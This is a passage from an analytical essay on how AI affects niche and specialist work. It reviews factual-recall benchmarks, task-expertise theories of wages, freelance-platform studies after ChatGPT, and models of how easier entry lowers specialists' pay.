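The test was small, and it mixed up different abilities. Picking out the seventh digit of a number requires counting rather than rare knowledge. The three names in the test, including Raghavan, are all famous or fairly famous, so they provide little evidence about the far tail.

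Newer models recall much more. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models without search on about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many questions resembled Kausik's, asking for a computer scientist's field and one paper, colleague or institution connected with them. GPT-5.5, since superseded, averaged 82.6% across the tiers and scored 67.4% on the second-rarest. The best models scored about 22% to 28% on the rarest. Those scores are low partly by design, because Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them, and the rarest tier holds questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not answer.

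Models also fail to retrieve facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the preceding text from Wikipedia. They then asked about the same fact in ordinary questions. For Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
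| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled, of those stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled after the model reasons first | About 83% | About 96% |

The models had therefore stored most of the obscure facts but had more trouble recalling them, and extra reasoning closed almost half of the gap. Wikipedia leaves out most people and most specialist knowledge, so models probably store a much smaller share of the facts further down the tail.

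How well work can be divided between AI and people depends partly on whether a model can recognize questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests difficult factual recall and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 means it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly, so it was much better at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly. On an earlier version of the test, which included easier questions, the best models in November 2025 gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

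In Kausik's example, software handles the common requests and a person handles the rest. This works only if the software or the person can tell which requests are which. A model like Gemini 4 Carbon could hand most of the requests it can't answer to a person, while a person would have to check far more of Fable 5.1's answers.

Search helps most when a model answers few questions correctly without it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results from late 2025 for separate tests with and without search. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% without search and 73.2% with it, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

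### What the rule implies in 2026

Kausik's minimum condition for broad displacement was that AI could do "long-tail tasks that humans perform with ease". The hardest recall questions go beyond this condition, because few people could answer them from memory. Anyone with a search engine can look up a little-known executive, and Bing could do so in 2023. Today's models have largely met the condition for looking up facts.

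AI models haven't met the standard for human work across whole jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their own research organization, including graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks required gathering context and using tools, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest and strongest, met the standard for an employee.

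A generous reading of the 65% is that AI could handle 65% of requests in such a job. On Kausik's curve, AI would then satisfy fewer than half of the clients without a person's help, so a worker who covered the rest would still produce more than before. His rule therefore still predicts that AI will help these workers, but software is no longer far from the 80% at which they would be no better off than before AI. The actual gap is wider, because a model can score 65% with work that isn't good enough to use. Occupations with a narrower range of tasks could pass the threshold sooner, as switchboard operators did.

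The rule also assumes that automation starts with common tasks and moves to rarer ones, but recent models don't follow that order. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, yet the model didn't meet the standard for Epoch's everyday work.

The price of AI models could also lead a company to automate an engineer's rare, difficult problems first and leave the engineer with routine work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best models are already too expensive for many tasks, so they will matter most in valuable fields such as chip design and quantitative trading.

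### Common tasks and expert tasks

Autor and Thompson sort tasks by how much expertise they require, not by how common they are. When automation removes the simple parts of a job, fewer people can do what remains, and they earn more. When it removes the difficult parts, more people qualify and pay falls.

Their main example compares two office jobs that seemed likely to disappear as computers spread. Over about 40 years, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their number fell by 32%. Software had taken over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them the harder work of reconciling accounts. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their number grew by 175%. Scanners and stock-management systems had taken over tracking and pricing, leaving them mostly counting and shelving. The total paid to all accounting clerks fell by about 5%, while the total paid to all inventory clerks more than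 doubled.

Common tasks can be expert and rare ones can be simple, so the two accounts sometimes disagree:

| Tasks that AI takes over | Kausik's prediction for pay | Autor and Thompson's prediction for pay |
|---|---|---|
| Common and simple | May rise | Rises |
| Common and expert | May rise | Falls |
| Rare and simple | Comes under pressure | Rises |
| Rare and expert | Comes under pressure | Falls |

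Inventory clerks belong in the second row, since tracking and pricing were everyday tasks that took training. Their falling wages support Autor and Thompson. Online shopping also caused a boom in warehouse work, which probably explains much of the job growth. But higher demand alone would have raised wages, so the fall suggests that the work had become open to more people.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern more widely, across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They judged the expertise of each task by how specialized the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, a large change, its wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to move the other way. Occupations that lost tasks overall tended to lose both jobs and pay, so the amount of work that AI removes still matters.

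The same tool can affect two people in one occupation differently. A senior programmer who hands routine code to an AI has more time for design, but a junior programmer may have been hired mainly to write that code. Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall, and think employment could rise as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field. If pay and employment both fell for junior programmers, that would suggest AI was reducing demand for their work more than it was opening the job to others.

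## Freelancers and specialists since ChatGPT

Online freelance markets are a good place to see whether AI is shrinking niche work, because they record the jobs clients post, the skills required, who bids and what clients pay. Clients can also stop hiring immediately, so any effect should appear there early. If Kausik is right that AI helps specialists as long as it can do only their common tasks, demand should have fallen for common skills but not for rare ones.

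### Lost work among writers and image makers

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, writers, editors and proofreaders took on 2% fewer jobs a month than they otherwise would have, and earned 5.2% less. Designers, artists and image editors took on 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier in 2022.

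The 2% figure probably understates the damage. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level. Most freelancers have no new job in most months, and the formula the economists used to handle those zeros tends to shrink percentage changes. They could also see only profiles still active in April 2023, so the data omit anyone who had already given up.

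Freelance writers and image makers who had earned more in the past lost more work, and a high success rate or a "Top Rated" badge gave no clear protection, though many of these estimates could be due to chance. The most prolific illustrators on the art site Pixiv also cut back most. Hui and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The best freelancers may do the kinds of job that AI replaces most easily, weaker ones may gain more from using AI themselves, and the best charged more and didn't cut their prices much when a cheap substitute arrived.

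These results don't fit a superstar effect, in which the top freelancers take work from the rest. But the economists don't report what share of jobs or pay went to the top few, and neither do the other platform studies described here. They also can't compare rare skills with common ones, because they group freelancers by broad occupation.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared jobs that AI could easily automate with jobs that depend more on manual effort. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the study used 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023 and found that, relative to posts for the manual jobs, posts fell 21% for writing and coding and 17% for images. The study sorted jobs into only 15 clusters, too few to isolate rare skills.

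### Common skills and rare ones

The most detailed comparison of skills comes from Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*. They sorted more than 3 million posts from 2021 to 2023 into 116 clusters and labelled each one with GPT-4o's help. In 12 "substitutable" clusters, a non-expert with a language model could do about as well as an expert. In 59 "complementary" clusters, the work still required an expert, but a language model could halve the time it took. The other 45 were largely unaffected.

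After ChatGPT's release, posts for substitutable skills fell by 24% relative to unaffected ones. Since posts for unaffected skills grew by 17%, the actual fall was about 11%. (The paper says 7%, because it adds the two percentages instead of multiplying the changes.) Complementary skills as a group showed no clear change, but individual clusters varied widely:

| Skill cluster | Change in posts, relative to unaffected skills |
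|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% |
| Writing about real estate | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog writing | −20% |
| Machine learning | +24% or +29% (the paper gives both) |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

The results for translation fit Kausik's prediction, but the results for writing don't. Demand for translation fell more for Western European languages than for less common ones such as Arabic and Hebrew, in which language models were weaker. In writing, blogs were the largest affected cluster, yet they lost a smaller share of job posts than the narrower specialties of real-estate writing and "about us" pages. Rarity seems to have protected a skill only when it also made the work hard for a model. Demand for fiction writing held up even though ChatGPT could write stories.

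The estimates for single clusters are less reliable than the averages. The method also can't measure the far tail, because each cluster needed at least 1,000 posts and the researchers merged small clusters whose numbers fluctuated. Skills that clients mentioned only a handful of times, such as particular sign languages, have no separate estimate.

Posts for substitutable work expected to last up to three weeks fell by about 25%, while the declines for longer jobs were smaller and could be due to chance. The drop in short jobs matters for niche work because specialists often depend on small jobs from many occasional clients, such as a shop that needs one page translated. Posts seeking novices in complementary fields also fell, by about 15%. Companies may have given AI tools to their own junior staff instead of hiring junior freelancers.

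### More bidders, and a move into programming

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses job posts, bids and completed transactions from one platform between September 2021 and August 2023. It groups jobs with similar skill tags into 1,082 submarkets. In the submarkets most exposed to language models, posts fell by about 20% relative to the others, bids by 15% and the value of transactions by 27%. (The paper reports 22%, 17% and 32% because it treats its logarithmic estimates as percentages.) Because bids fell less than posts, each remaining job attracted about 15% more bids.

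The study's main estimates count every submarket equally, and a typical one had only about 20 posts a month, so the decline wasn't confined to a few huge categories. But the study doesn't report whether small submarkets did better or worse than large ones, a comparison that would have directly tested the effect on the long tail.

It does show people trying work they had done less of before. Among the exposed submarkets, job posts fell about as much in programming as elsewhere, but bids fell much less. Newly registered freelancers didn't explain the difference, so existing ones must have moved toward programming. They had good reason to, since programming jobs paid $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs.

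Most of the freelancers who moved toward programming work were already doing well. Among freelancers with a perfect rating, those whose earlier work was exposed to ChatGPT raised the programming content of the jobs they bid on by about 7 percentage points, from a base of 36%. The increase was 1.4 points among everyone else. Exposed freelancers who moved earned about 12% more per bid, while those who did not move lost about a fifth of their monthly income from the platform. Some of that gap may reflect ability rather than the move itself.

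This is only partial evidence that AI opens specialties to outsiders. A bid doesn't show that a freelancer can do the job well. Programming is also one of the most common kinds of work on the platform, so these freelancers were moving toward the head of the market. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Yiu and colleagues in which exposed freelancers left their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts, although their specialized knowledge limited how far they could go.

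AI may also help people enter a field without teaching them much about it. According to *From Producing to Validating* (2026), freelancers use AI to explore unfamiliar skills but don't trust it as their main teacher. The paper argues that falling pay could leave them no time to learn a skill properly, and that their shallow skills could then push their pay down further. This spiral is plausible but hasn't been measured. Of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 21 used generative AI and 16, including 13 of those users, said it was replacing human work. One designer said that AI took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days.

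### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

ChatGPT came out as the pandemic boom in remote work was fading, about eight months after the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Clients may simply have had less money to spend on freelancers.

The platform studies compare work that is more and less exposed to generative AI over the same months, as Goldberg and Lam did with stock images, so a downturn that cuts all freelance work equally doesn't affect the comparison. A downturn could still distort the results if writing or coding is more sensitive to the economy than the comparison jobs.

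Higher interest rates and a general slump seem unlikely to explain most of the fall in writing and translation. Teutloff and colleagues found that the three groups of skills had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's launch. They found no effect when they treated May 2022, when interest rates were already rising, as the launch date. A general slump is also hard to reconcile with the 17% growth in posts for unaffected skills, and there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt French translators more than Arabic ones.

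The other studies' checks do less to rule out rising interest rates as a cause. Hui and colleagues compared freelancers with themselves a year earlier, which accounts for seasonal swings. They also found similar losses after two launches, but the image generators' launch in April 2022 came just after the first rate rise. Liu and colleagues tested a false launch date in November 2021 and found no effect, but rates had not yet risen then. Adding economic controls barely changed their results, though they say they can't rule out every outside influence. The doubt is greatest for programming, since expensive borrowing probably hurt technology start-ups more than most other clients.

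Comparing groups can also exaggerate AI's effect. If a company saves money by generating its blog posts with AI and spends it on a video, job posts for writing fall and job posts for video rise. The gap between them then widens by more than the fall in writing jobs, which is one reason to consider the 11% fall as well as the 24%.

### Freelance work in 2025 and 2026

All these studies end by September 2023, when models were far weaker than today's. Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, provide newer figures by comparing the work clients posted on Upwork with what people asked ChatGPT to do. The early 2025 shares below are calculated from the changes they report.

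| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | 0.2% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Corporate and contract law | 3.9% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Civil and structural engineering | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
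| Data extraction | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

A category's size doesn't predict whether it gained share. Some small categories gained and others lost, while web development, a very common skill, lost about 2 percentage points, more than any other category. ChatGPT use is a better predictor, though an imperfect one. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 categories changed as we would expect if people were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT: they lost share if ChatGPT use was relatively high or gained share if it was low. But mobile development grew even as AI made it much easier for people to build their own apps.

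These figures are shares of posts, and total Upwork posts fell between early 2023 and early 2025, so a category could have gained share while shrinking. Content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as the total. The figures also have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in what clients want.

Work that involves AI has become more varied. Chin and colleagues measured this with the "effective number" of tasks, which is

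1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … )

where each *s* is one task's share of the total. Ten equally common tasks give an effective number of 10, and the number falls if a few of them dominate. Among AI-related posts it rose from 14.6 in early 2023 to 21.2 in late 2025. That is a thicker tail, but much of the change comes from one item in the head. Building chatbots and machine-learning models fell from 21.8% to 17.8% of these tasks, which by itself would account for somewhere between half and two-thirds of the rise.

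AI-related posts also combine tasks in unusual ways. On average, 8.4% of the task pairs in such a post had appeared together in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other posts. Nearly all of these rare pairs combined tasks that clients had often requested separately. A new niche can therefore come from combining familiar skills, such as chatbot development and computer vision, and a freelancer with both may face few rivals.

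Fixed-price budgets for AI-related posts were about 52% higher than for other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates differed by only about 1.5%, but AI-related hourly contracts involved 41% more hours. AI-related projects were therefore bigger, but not much better paid by the hour. If one freelancer now does what three specialists used to do, bigger projects could mean work for fewer people. The report doesn't give the number of freelancers who shared the work.

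### Employers rewriting jobs

Outside freelancing, a specialty can change without disappearing. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) sampled 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each posting and judge which generative AI could speed up substantially.

From the third quarter of 2023, the share of such tasks was lower than before. About 52% of the decline came from employers shifting their hiring toward less exposed jobs. Another 39.5% came from changes to the tasks within the same kinds of job, and the rest came from the two combined. Employers adjusted senior hiring mostly by changing which jobs they advertised, while for junior jobs they also changed the work involved.

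The study doesn't compare common occupations with rare ones. It also has no unaffected group of employers, so the objection that wider economic forces explain the results is stronger here than for the freelance studies. Wang and colleagues note this rival explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring.

### How an easier task can widen entry and lower pay

When AI makes a task easier, it can raise a specialist's output and let more people become specialists. These changes push pay in opposite directions. Suppose AI multiplies the work each person does in an hour by *G* and the number of qualified people by *S*, and everyone works as many hours as before. If ε is the size of the price elasticity of demand, hourly pay changes by a factor of

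*G*^(1 − 1/ε) / *S*^(1/ε)

Suppose ten people can translate Norwegian shipping contracts and each earns $60 an hour:

| What AI does | Qualified translators | Work done per hour | Hourly pay if ε is 1 | Hourly pay if ε is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | $60 | $60 |
| Doubles each translator's speed | 10 | 2 | $60 | $85 |
| Lets ten more people qualify | 20 | 1 | $30 | $42 |
| Both | 20 | 2 | $30 | $60 |

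In the third row, clients get twice as much of a niche service at a lower price, and twice as many people provide it. The original translators are still worse off, because part of their pay depended on how few people could do the work.

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) estimates how much AI raises productivity and opens up entry in 923 American occupations, using language models to rate how much expertise each task requires with and without AI. Occupations in the upper middle of the wage range gained a lot of productivity but also became open to many more workers. The most expert occupations gained productivity but attracted few entrants, because hardly anyone was close to qualifying. By this reasoning, specialists are protected more by a shortage of people with nearly enough expertise to compete with them than by low demand for their service.

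The entry effect may take years to appear. In a version of the model that includes the cost of retraining, wider entry reduces wage inequality between occupations by about 9% in the long run, and 80% of that reduction happens within nine years.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) presents a different model, in which workers learn on the job. In the model, the occupations that gain the most workers are often those where relative wages fall most, much as Autor and Thompson found for inventory clerks. Workers also learn less from easier tasks, so average skill levels decline.

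The two models differ on whether wage inequality rises overall. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's main calculation, inequality between occupations rises because productivity gains increase it more than wider entry reduces it. In Althoff and Reichardt's middle scenario, the ratio of high wages to low wages falls by 24%, or by 15% if less skilled workers find AI harder to adopt. Both models rely on language models' ratings of what AI can do, so they are more useful for understanding how these effects work than for estimating their size.

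Hosseini and Lichtinger cite some direct evidence on pay from Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries after ChatGPT's release. Advertised wages rose where automation left workers with more expert tasks, but not where it left them with simpler ones.

On freelance platforms, the evidence for more competition is clearer than the evidence for lower prices. Liu and colleagues found that bids per job rose about 12% more in programming than in other fields exposed to AI, which is consistent with more freelancers entering programming. Teutloff and colleagues found about 22% more applicants per job in fields where AI can substitute for freelancers, but nearly all of that increase came from a drop in job posts. The average budget that clients posted did not clearly change. Freelancers may still have accepted less than the posted budget, and average prices leave out those who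 won no work.
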